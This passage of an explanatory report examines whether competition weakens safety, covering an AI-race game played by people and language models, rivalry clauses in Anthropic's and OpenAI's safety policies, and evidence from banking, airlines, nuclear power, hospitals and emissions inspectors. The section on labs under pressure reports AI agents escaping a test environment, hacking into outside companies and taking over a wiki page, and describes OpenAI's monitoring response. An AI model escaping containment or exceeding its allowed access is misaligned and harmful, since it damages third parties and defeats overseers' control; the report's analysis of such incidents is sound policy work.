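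The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The payoffs give players a reason to follow, since with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, someone facing a rival who chooses Unsafe for all nine rounds can expect about 27 units by doing the same and 5 by always choosing Safe. However, some of the pattern may reflect pairs in which both players were bold. When Domingos and Han allowed each pair its own baseline, the comparable estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance.

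The experiment varied only the maximum risk. Every player had one rival, so the results cannot show whether people take more risks with four rivals than with one, or fewer with none. The three groups played on different dates, so differences between them may partly reflect who signed up. Players also bore all of the risk they took, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the lab, which gives a real lab less reason to be careful than these players had.

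### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-company game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose Unsafe least often, at 17 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it most often, at 83 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people.

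Each model's play also varied much less than the human group's. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the games into eleven common patterns of play. The human games covered all eleven, while nearly all the games played by the two Claude models fell into two.

The models also responded to risk differently. The table compares five of them with people and with an evolutionary simulation, in which players gradually copy the strategies that earn most.

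| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Evolutionary simulation | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The simulation predicts that risky play will almost disappear at the highest risk, but people's behavior barely changed. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closer to the prediction, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

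Only two small OpenAI models played in races with more than two companies. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies.

These results do little to settle the dispute about how many labs are best. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk, and had no matching two-company races. Adding companies also changed the payoffs. If everyone chooses Safe, each company earns 1 unit a round when there are two companies, breaks even when there are four, and loses 0.2 units when there are five. Winning outright also becomes more valuable, because a sole winner gets 50 units more than it would in a two-way tie and 80 more than in a five-way tie. Pham and colleagues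 therefore do not attribute the differences to group size.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano did behave as the title of the human study suggests, choosing Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when last. But the order reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63 per cent of the time and those in last place 50 per cent. In the two-company game, changing that description from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Instructions thus affected the models much more than anything about their rivals did in the multi-company races.

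It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on an older small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. This is a reason for caution about the results, but it does not show that the seven models compared with people misunderstood the game, because Qwen was not one of them.

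### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Frontier labs publish voluntary policies on the protections a dangerous model would need. Anthropic's policy originally did not depend on what other labs did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

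That changed when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. An appendix sets out three promises that depend on what competitors do.

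| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
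| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In the July 2026 version, it means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

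None of the three promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two promises that do involve delay are less likely to take effect as the number of labs grows, because one requires that no competitor be close and the other that every relevant competitor be careful. If, for illustration, each rival independently had an 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, all of them would be careful enough 64 per cent of the time with two rivals, but only 41 per cent with four.

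Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the same three promises. It also says that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, which falls short of a commitment to pause. Anthropic first said this in April, in a round of changes it called mostly clarifications.

Anthropic's February revision is probably the clearest sign that competition weakens safety promises, because the company gave competition as its reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to a forecast about rivals, not to a particular release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow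 the company closely think it broke its commitments. An Anthropic board member defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. A company might also blame its rivals for a change it wanted for other reasons, and outsiders cannot rule that out from its published documents.

OpenAI had made its own safeguards partly dependent on rivals ten months earlier. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with "High" or "Critical" capabilities there without comparable safeguards. High capabilities make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while Critical ones open up new routes. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly,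 and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

The last condition requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival, but if that rival has almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still comply. The condition on overall risk should prevent this. However, it may become easier to satisfy as the number of dangerous systems available to the public grows, because each further release then adds less to the total risk. More rivals also make it more likely that at least one will trigger the clause. With the same illustrative odds as before, the chance is 36 per cent with two rivals and 59 per cent with four.

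OpenAI was still using the framework in 2026. In May, when it published a separate document on legal compliance, it called the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). In September it applied the framework to a new model, Astra, which *Path to Astra* describes as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### What labs have done under pressure

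There is little evidence that a rival's release made a lab cut its testing short. In covering OpenAI's 2025 revision, The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Competition became much stronger over that period, which fits the theory that rivalry reduces testing, but better automated tests could also have shortened the reviews. Linking a cut to a particular rival would require knowing how much testing the lab had planned before that rival's release, and labs seldom publish such plans.

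OpenAI's response to a security incident in 2026 is a clearer case, and it points the other way. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication. The company also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

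OpenAI did not make any of these steps conditional on what its rivals did. This counts somewhat against the claim, made in a petition signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, that no lab can slow down alone. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and in Gan's calibration a head start of that length improves a rival's odds by only about 4 per cent. A security breach and signs of dangerous capabilities had also given OpenAI strong reasons of its own to pause. Nobody can observe whether it would have paused for longer with only one serious competitor.

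Public knowledge of such episodes also depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

Rivalry can also lead labs to copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic (2026) credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. GovAI notes that such frameworks later became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so one lab's voluntary policy helped produce rules for its competitors too. But publishing a similar policy is much easier than delaying a model. Anthropic promises to match a rival's better safeguard only if the cost would be similar to or lower than the rival's, and even then it does not promise to wait.

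## Competition and risk-taking in banking

Banking has the most developed research on whether competition makes firms reckless. American lawmakers long assumed that it does. Kenneth Scott, a law professor at Stanford, described the Banking Act of 1933 as setting up a cartel to divide markets and fix prices, because people at the time blamed "excessive competition" for business failures. Economists now call the idea that competition makes banks riskier the competition–fragility view, and the idea that it makes them safer the competition–stability view.

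### What a bank stands to lose

The fragility view rests on a bank's charter value, which *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (Furlong and Kwan, 2006) defines as the present value of the extra profits the bank expects from its market power. For example, limited entry can let a bank earn more by paying depositors less. If the bank fails, its owners lose those future profits.

Suppose a bank takes 100 from insured depositors and pays them no interest. It can make a safe loan that always repays 104, or a risky loan that has an 80 per cent chance of repaying 110 and otherwise repays 50. The risky loan repays 98 on average, so it loses money on average. But the owners have limited liability, so if the loan repays only 50, the insurer covers the other 50 owed to depositors. The owners therefore expect to make 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the risky loan and 4 from the safe one.

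If the bank also has a charter value of V, which the owners keep only if the bank survives, the safe loan is worth 4 + V to them and the risky loan 8 + 0.8V. They therefore choose the safe loan if V is above 20. If V is 30, the safe loan is worth 34 and the risky one 32. If new competitors reduce V to 10, the values fall to 14 and 16, and the owners choose the risky loan.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for decades but ran into trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley studied 85 large bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1970 to 1986, and measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of their assets to the value in their accounts. As Furlong and Kwan recount, the average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had only partly recovered by the mid-1980s. It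 tended to fall when states let banks open more branches in-state, but looser rules on banking across state lines had no statistically significant effect. Keeley also found that risk increased as charter values fell.

The savings and loan crisis shows what can happen when firms have little left to lose. Savings and loans, also called thrifts, were lenders that specialised in mortgages. The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* counts 43 insolvent thrifts in 1980 and 515 in 1983, when they held $285 billion in assets, about a third of the industry's total. Their insurer had only $6.4 billion in reserves that year. By 1989 it was about $90 billion short, according to Treasury estimates reported in the FRBSF Weekly Letter's *The Thrift Insurance Crisis* (1989). The Weekly Letter says the catalyst was an unexpected rise in interest rates from late 1979 to 1981, so competition did not start the crisis.

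### When high prices make borrowers take risks

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence for the fragility view "mixed" and argued that market power can make banks riskier. In their model, borrowers choose how much risk to take, and higher interest rates lead them to take more.

For example, suppose a business borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that pays 112 and a risky one that has a 70 per cent chance of paying 116 and otherwise fails. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, the safe project earns the owner 10 and the risky one an average of 0.7 × 14 = 9.8. At 8 per cent, the safe project earns 4 and the risky one an average of 5.6. The business therefore has a reason to take more risk when it borrows from a monopoly bank that charges 8 per cent than from a competitive bank that charges 2 per cent.

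Boyd and de Nicoló assume that either all of a bank's loans fail or none do. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2008) drops this assumption, which introduces an opposing effect. When only some loans fail, the interest on the others helps cover the losses, and competition reduces that interest. A bank with no capital of its own fails when more than a share r/(r + λ) of its loans default, where r is the loan rate and λ is the fraction of a loan lost in a default.

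In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's main example, λ is 0.45 and the average default rate is 1 per cent plus half the loan rate. With moderately correlated defaults, their formulas give these results for three loan rates.

| Loan rate | Average share of loans that default | Share of defaults that makes the bank fail | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | above 53% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 11% | above 31% | 4.1% |
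| 2% | 2% | above 4.3% | 12.5% |

Reducing the interest rate on loans from 50 to 20 per cent makes the bank safer because its borrowers become much more careful. A further cut to 2 per cent makes the bank more dangerous, even though few loans default, because it earns too little to absorb a bad year. Risk therefore follows a U-shape as competition increases. In this example it is lowest with three banks, but the safest number is about ten if borrowers respond twice as strongly to interest rates, and one if they barely respond. Martinez-Miera and Repullo chose their figures to illustrate the possible shapes, not to describe real banks.

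Banks can fail more often without becoming more reckless. In the model in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, banks respond to lower margins by making safer loans, but they still fail more often because the lower margins raise the risk of failure by more than the safer loans reduce it.

### Evidence from American deregulation

These theories are hard to test by comparing competitive markets with concentrated ones, because bank failures also change the number of competitors. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) uses a change in the law instead. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. Between 1982 and 1995 they removed these barriers, each on its own timetable and often for only a few states at a time. California, for instance, admitted banks from Arizona, Oregon and four other states in 1987, and from Nevada in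 1989.

Jiang and colleagues combined these dates with distance. Banks tend to expand into nearby places, so when California opened to Arizona banks, banks in southern California faced more new competition than those in the north. This let them compare banks in the same state and year, which rules out explanations such as a statewide recession. Their sample covered 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995.

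Jiang and colleagues used nine measures of risk based on share prices, including how much a bank's shares moved from day to day, their average loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days, and how far they fell when the whole market did badly. All nine rose with competition. A bank that moved from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition had share prices about 48 per cent more volatile, or about 62 per cent if the paper's change in logarithms is converted exactly to a percentage. Banks facing more competition also earned lower profits, lent more to new customers and relied more on activities such as trading.

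Charter value also fell, by an estimated 44 per cent, though the fall itself is more believable than its size. The figure seems too large if it was calculated using Keeley's method, because a bank's debts make up most of both the market value and the accounting value he compared.

The results also depend on the measure of competition. When Jiang and colleagues used only the date a state first opened its borders, or the concentration of its banks, they found no significant effect. They argue that these cruder measures mix competition with other changes in the state, which is plausible. However, Furlong and Kwan describe an earlier study by Jayaratne and Strahan, which found that loan losses fell after states allowed statewide branching, partly because efficient banks grew at the expense of weaker ones. A bank's share price can also be volatile without the bank failing. Even so, the study by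 Jiang and colleagues is the strongest evidence here that competition itself increased risk, and they reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2023.

### Why the effect differs between countries

*Bank competition and stability* (Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens, 2013) studied banks in 79 countries from 1994 to 2009. It measured market power by how far a bank's prices exceed its marginal costs, and safety by the Z-score. The Z-score adds a bank's average return on assets to its ratio of equity to assets, then divides the sum by the standard deviation of returns. A bank with an average return of 1 per cent, an equity ratio of 9 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent has a Z-score of 20, so its returns would have to fall 20 standard deviations below average to wipe out its equity.

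On average, banks with less market power were less safe, but the strength of the relationship varied greatly. In Beck and colleagues' base case, a fall of one standard deviation in market power is associated with a 17 per cent lower Z-score. With more generous deposit insurance and tighter limits on what banks may do, the figure is 37 per cent. Generous insurance makes risk-taking more attractive. Limits on activities may keep banks in the same few markets when competition increases, so that they all take similar risks. These are correlations, and both measures depend on profits, which could exaggerate the link. In the World Bank's *Bank Competition and Stability*, Beck argues that regulation and supervision matter more for fragility than the degree of competition does.

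Beck and colleagues also report that earlier research found systemic crises to be less common both in countries with more concentrated banking systems and in countries with more competitive ones. Both findings can be true because a few large banks may compete fiercely. A concentration index such as the HHI is therefore a poor guide to how much competitive pressure firms are under.

### Too big to fail

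Concentration can itself create danger if a bank becomes so large that people expect the government to rescue it. In the earlier example, suppose the bank borrows from uninsured lenders who can see which loan it makes. If it makes the risky loan, the lenders recover only 50 one time in five, so they would need a promise of 112.5 to break even. The loan never repays more than 110, so nobody would finance it. If the lenders expect a rescue, they will accept a promise of 100, and the gamble becomes profitable again. The owners may still be careful if a rescue would protect the lenders but wipe out the owners' stake.

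Congress tried to limit such rescues in 1991. Under the new law, a rescue required the Treasury secretary's approval and a two-thirds vote of both the Federal Reserve's board and the deposit insurer's directors, according to *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005). But writing the exception into law may have made rescues seem more certain. Meanwhile, the ten largest bank holding companies' share of the industry's assets rose from 35 per cent in 1992 to 61 per cent in 2004.

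In their 2006 study, Furlong and Kwan found that size increasingly reduced relative charter value among the very largest banks, which suggests that investors were not paying more for an implied government guarantee. However, their data end in 2003, before the US government rescued several of the largest banks in 2008.

Breaking up large banks would not necessarily stop banks from expecting a government rescue. Beck and colleagues explain that a government may also step in when many small banks fail together. This "too many to fail" problem gives banks a reason to take the same risks as their competitors.

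### Capital rules, examinations and Glass–Steagall

Capital rules require owners to put more of their own money at risk. If the owners in the example supply k of the 100 that the bank lends, and k is below 50, the safe loan is worth 4 + k + V to them and the risky loan is worth 8 + 0.8(k + V). They choose the safe loan if k + V is above 20, so capital can replace lost charter value unit for unit. When competition reduces V to 10, a capital requirement just above 10 is enough to make them choose the safe loan.

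Furlong and Kwan found that charter value restrained risk-taking by American banks less after the early 1990s, when the banks held more capital and faced stricter supervision. Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017) found that banks facing more competition after deregulation aimed for higher capital ratios, which would offset some of the added risk.

A capital requirement works only if somebody checks the accounts, since a bank can hide losses by overvaluing bad loans. Examiners therefore inspect banks' loans and, increasingly, their risk management. *FIRREA and Deposit Insurance Reform* (FRBSF Weekly Letter, 1989) describes how Congress, after the thrift crisis, gave regulators more power to restrict risky activities and close insolvent thrifts promptly. The 1991 law added "prompt corrective action", which requires the insurer to intervene as a bank's capital falls, while its owners still have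 money to lose.

The Glass–Steagall provisions of the 1933 Act changed the structure of the industry by separating commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, from investment banks, which issue and trade securities. One aim was to keep insured deposits from supporting speculation in securities. The Act also created federal deposit insurance and let regulators limit the interest that banks paid on deposits. Bank failures were rare for decades afterwards, but this cannot be attributed to the separation alone, because deposit insurance and limits on competition were in force at the same time.

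The separation weakened long before Congress ended it. In 1987 the Federal Reserve first let banks' parent companies own subsidiaries that did a limited amount of securities business. In 1998 Citicorp, expecting the law to change, merged with Travelers, an insurance group that also owned a large securities firm. The Gramm–Leach–Bliley Act of 1999 allowed banks, securities firms and insurers to share an owner, though it kept most limits on what a bank itself could do.

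Furlong and Kwan review event studies that found shareholders of larger banks gained when the 1999 Act passed. Investors may have expected more efficient companies or larger implied guarantees, and the gains are consistent with either. Other research they cite suggests that combining banking with securities can spread risk. Repeal is also harder to study than interstate deregulation because it applied to the whole country at once, after twelve years of exceptions.

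The 2008 crisis only partly supports blaming repeal. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks without a large commercial bank, and Washington Mutual was a thrift, so the old separation would have allowed all three. Citigroup, the product of the 1998 merger, did need a rescue. Thrifts had also failed in large numbers in the 1980s, when their specialisation in mortgages left them exposed to the same rise in interest rates. Anyone proposing a similar split between cloud companies and AI labs needs to consider whether it would leave labs dependent on the same risky bet.

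### From banks to AI labs

Shareholders in AI labs also have limited liability, and outsiders would bear most of the harm from an AI catastrophe. The possible losses are much larger than in banking. Taxpayers could cover the thrift insurer's $90 billion shortfall, but no lab has enough capital to compensate the victims of a pandemic.

Charter value is probably a weaker restraint on labs than on banks. A bank that makes enough bad loans runs out of money, but a lab may keep its customers even if its model harms outsiders. A bank also keeps earning its extra profits as long as it survives, whereas a lab may have to beat its rivals to earn them. In Gan's model of the AI race, the value of a lab's existing business makes it more cautious, as charter value does for a bank, while a larger prize for winning makes it race harder. Protecting labs' future profits could therefore make them race harder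 if most of those profits go to the winner. The stability view is even harder to apply, because a high price for an AI model does not obviously push customers into riskier projects the way a high loan rate pushes borrowers.

Investors may expect a government to rescue a lab whose collapse would hurt many other companies, even though no government insures labs' creditors. Anthropic's huge purchase commitments show how far the losses from such a collapse could spread. An expected rescue would make reckless expansion cheaper to finance, but it would do less to encourage labs to risk a physical catastrophe, which no bailout could reverse.

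Supervisors would also find labs harder to measure than banks. Banks have long records of loan losses, yet Furlong and Kwan judge that problems in measuring capital and risk seriously weakened the 1991 reforms. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes and no agreed equivalent of a capital ratio. Competition might make labs more transparent, since *Competition and Bank Opacity* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2016) found that banks facing more competition corrected their published accounts less often and made fewer unusual adjustments for expected loan losses. But banks report under common accounting rules, while labs still have considerable freedom to choose which tests to run and how to describe the results.

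## Competition and safety in airlines, nuclear power, hospitals and inspection

A bank failure mostly costs money, but a failure in an airline, a nuclear plant or a hospital can kill people. Governments opened all three industries to more competition at known dates, so researchers can compare safety before and after. American airlines and nuclear plants did not become measurably more dangerous. English hospitals seem to have done slightly worse when they competed on price, and mostly better when they competed at prices fixed by the government. Competition is more worrying among businesses that inspect or rate others, because their customers often want a lenient verdict.

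### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the federal Civil Aeronautics Board limited competition among American airlines. Deregulation let them compete on fares and enter new routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. McKenzie, in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, quotes critics such as the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who in 1990 blamed intense price competition for "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

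This criticism is based on the assumptions that competition reduces profits and that less profitable airlines spend less on safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the second assumption on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

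The basic estimate of the link between profits and safety is only marginally significant. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with its own record, which makes it less likely that good management explains both. The link seems strongest for small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents for the largest. Large airlines may borrow more easily for maintenance in a bad year, or the FAA may watch them more closely.

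The evidence on financial distress is mixed. Rose also studied hazardous incidents short of accidents, and found that mid-sized airlines reported fewer of them when they had more working capital, while small and large airlines reported more. Airlines may differ in how honestly they report, which makes incident counts less reliable than accident counts. A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University, which publicised the study. An airline in severe financial trouble may therefore be safer than one just short of its profit target.

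None of these studies isolates the effect of competition, since a recession or a rise in fuel prices also cuts margins. The effect of profits is also small compared with the long-term fall in accidents. In a version of Rose's model with a steady time trend, the accident rate fell by about 7 per cent a year, so losing 7.6 points of margin would cancel roughly one year of that improvement.

Accident rates kept falling after 1978. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, extended the 1955–77 trend and found that later accident rates stayed close to it, although those for 1987–90 were slightly above it. Rose also reviews a study by Oster and Zorn, who found that established airlines had 54 per cent fewer accidents per departure in 1979–85 than in 1970–78. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 per cent, which is evidence against the idea that airlines had skimped on maintenance.

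New airlines had a more mixed record. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about one in 11.8 million on established airlines and one in 870,000 on 19 new ones. But the second figure is based on only three fatal accidents, and most studies that count all accidents find that new airlines were no worse.

Better regulation may have helped too. The FAA tightened its rules for small commuter airlines around the time of deregulation, requiring better-qualified pilots, more training and more maintenance. These airlines' passenger fatality rate then fell by more than half, mainly because equipment failure, pilot error and weather caused fewer accidents.

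Passengers cannot see how well an airline maintains its aircraft, and a crash does not deter them for long. In the two weeks after a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided one. Within eight weeks, bookings were almost back to normal. The share price of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, barely reacted. A DC-10 crash in 1979 had cut the company's market value by about 10 per cent in four days, and the value fell by another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Rose suggests that investors in 1979 may have feared the regulator more than any loss of reputation.

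### Two manufacturers and the 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets. If they split the market equally, its HHI would be 5,000, more than twice the American threshold for high concentration. Yet they compete intensely. In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011, with American Airlines about to place a large order with Airbus, it decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead. This was faster and was likely to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators.

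The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. In a 2020 report, the majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed several factors, including the pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus and the company's concealment of information about MCAS. They also criticised the FAA for delegating much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who had conflicts of interest.

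Airlines are expert buyers of aircraft, but their expertise helped little because the pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. High concentration also limited how far they could punish Boeing afterwards, because an airline switching to Airbus would have had to wait years for a plane. This one case does not show whether two manufacturers are more dangerous than five, but it does show that two firms can still rush to match each other, so a merger may not end a race.

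### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

American nuclear plants allow a rare comparison of competing and protected firms under the same safety regulator. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared safety changes at the reactors that were sold with those at the reactors that were not, which removes any trend common to both groups, and found that safety improved at the reactors that were sold.

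In an article about the study, Hausman (2014) reports that these reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction. All three are rare, so the individual estimates are imprecise. Workers also received less radiation. Related research found that the reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, so the safety improvements did not come from running them less.

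Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns became more expensive for owners. A running reactor costs little to operate, so it earns a large margin on each unit of electricity. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power for $20 per megawatt-hour more than its running costs, each day offline costs its owner $480,000, plus any repairs. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs may lose much less. Better maintenance can therefore increase both profit and safety, as long as the regulator is willing to close an unsafe plant.

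The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this line of research. They found a much smaller effect on initiating events, and no statistically significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their points in *Comment*. They disagree about whether competition improved safety, but neither side reports that it did harm.

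Incident data can also mislead if plants change what they report. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear stations made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not change how much care they took. A closely watched plant could therefore report more incidents without being any less safe.

Hausman also cautions that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs. Owners also have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents because the Price–Anderson Act, passed in 1957 and repeatedly renewed, limits their liability. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the cover the Act required at about $660 million. The market gives owners a reason to avoid shutdowns, but the regulator still has to make them guard against a disaster whose cost would far exceed their liability.

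### The same hospitals under two pricing systems

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried two forms of hospital competition. Patients paid nothing under either. In the first, after 1991, public bodies and some family doctors bought care for patients and negotiated with hospitals over price and quality. These buyers had little information about quality, and the government did not publish hospitals' death rates until 1999.

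Propper, Burgess and Green (2000), in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, studied deaths after heart attacks at about 200 hospital trusts from 1995 to 1998. They measured competition by the number of trusts within a 30-minute drive, adjusted for population. On average, 19 per cent of heart-attack patients died in hospital. A rise in competition from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a death rate about 0.9 percentage points higher. Propper and colleagues allowed for patients' ages and local unemployment, but they could only compare places at a single time. Hospitals with many rivals tend to be in cities, where patients may be sicker in ways not recorded in the data. Burgess, Gossage and Propper (2008) also used the 1990s policy change and again found that competition appeared to reduce quality.

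In 2006 the government began setting fixed prices for nearly every treatment and required family doctors to offer patients a choice of hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. Before the reform, heart-attack death rates were higher where hospitals had more competition, but afterwards they were lower there. A 10 per cent fall in a hospital's HHI went with a 2.46 per cent fall in its heart-attack death rate, or about a third of a percentage point. Patients also went home sooner, and spending did not rise.

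Gaynor and colleagues found no such effect between 2001 and 2003, which suggests that an existing trend does not explain the result. Without the control variables, their estimate was statistically significant for deaths from all causes but not for heart-attack deaths in hospital. The version published in 2013 found that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016).

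Competition under fixed prices did not help every patient. In *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) studied planned operations, for which patients do choose a hospital. After the 2006 reform, emergency readmissions following a hip replacement rose by about 0.57 percentage points more at a hospital with the average number of rivals than at one with none. The rate before the reform was 5.72 per cent. Results for knee replacements also got worse, while those for heart bypass operations did not change.

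Moscelli and colleagues' model suggests why. Leaving aside waiting times, the hospital raises quality until

(p − c) × D + B = K

where p is the fixed price per patient and c is the cost of treating one more. D is the number of extra patients that a small improvement attracts, B is how much the staff value the improvement for its own sake, and K is what it costs directly. Giving patients more choice makes D larger. Suppose the price is £6,000 and an improvement attracts ten more patients. If each costs £5,000 to treat, the hospital gains £10,000, but if each costs £7,000, it loses £10,000. If more choice doubles the number of extra patients, it also doubles the gain or the loss. Moscelli and colleagues estimate that hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements than on bypasses, which fits the pattern. Fixed prices thus encourage quality only if they are high enough.

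### When inspectors and raters compete

Emissions inspectors and credit-rating agencies sell judgements about safety, so competition affects them differently. A driver wants a car to pass its emissions test whether or not it pollutes.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors passed more of the vehicles they tested. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The state capped prices, so facilities could not charge more for a more rigorous test and had few ways other than leniency to attract customers. New facilities also used leniency to win business. The number of nearby competitors was not random, but the loss of customers whose vehicles failed makes it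 more believable that competition caused the leniency.

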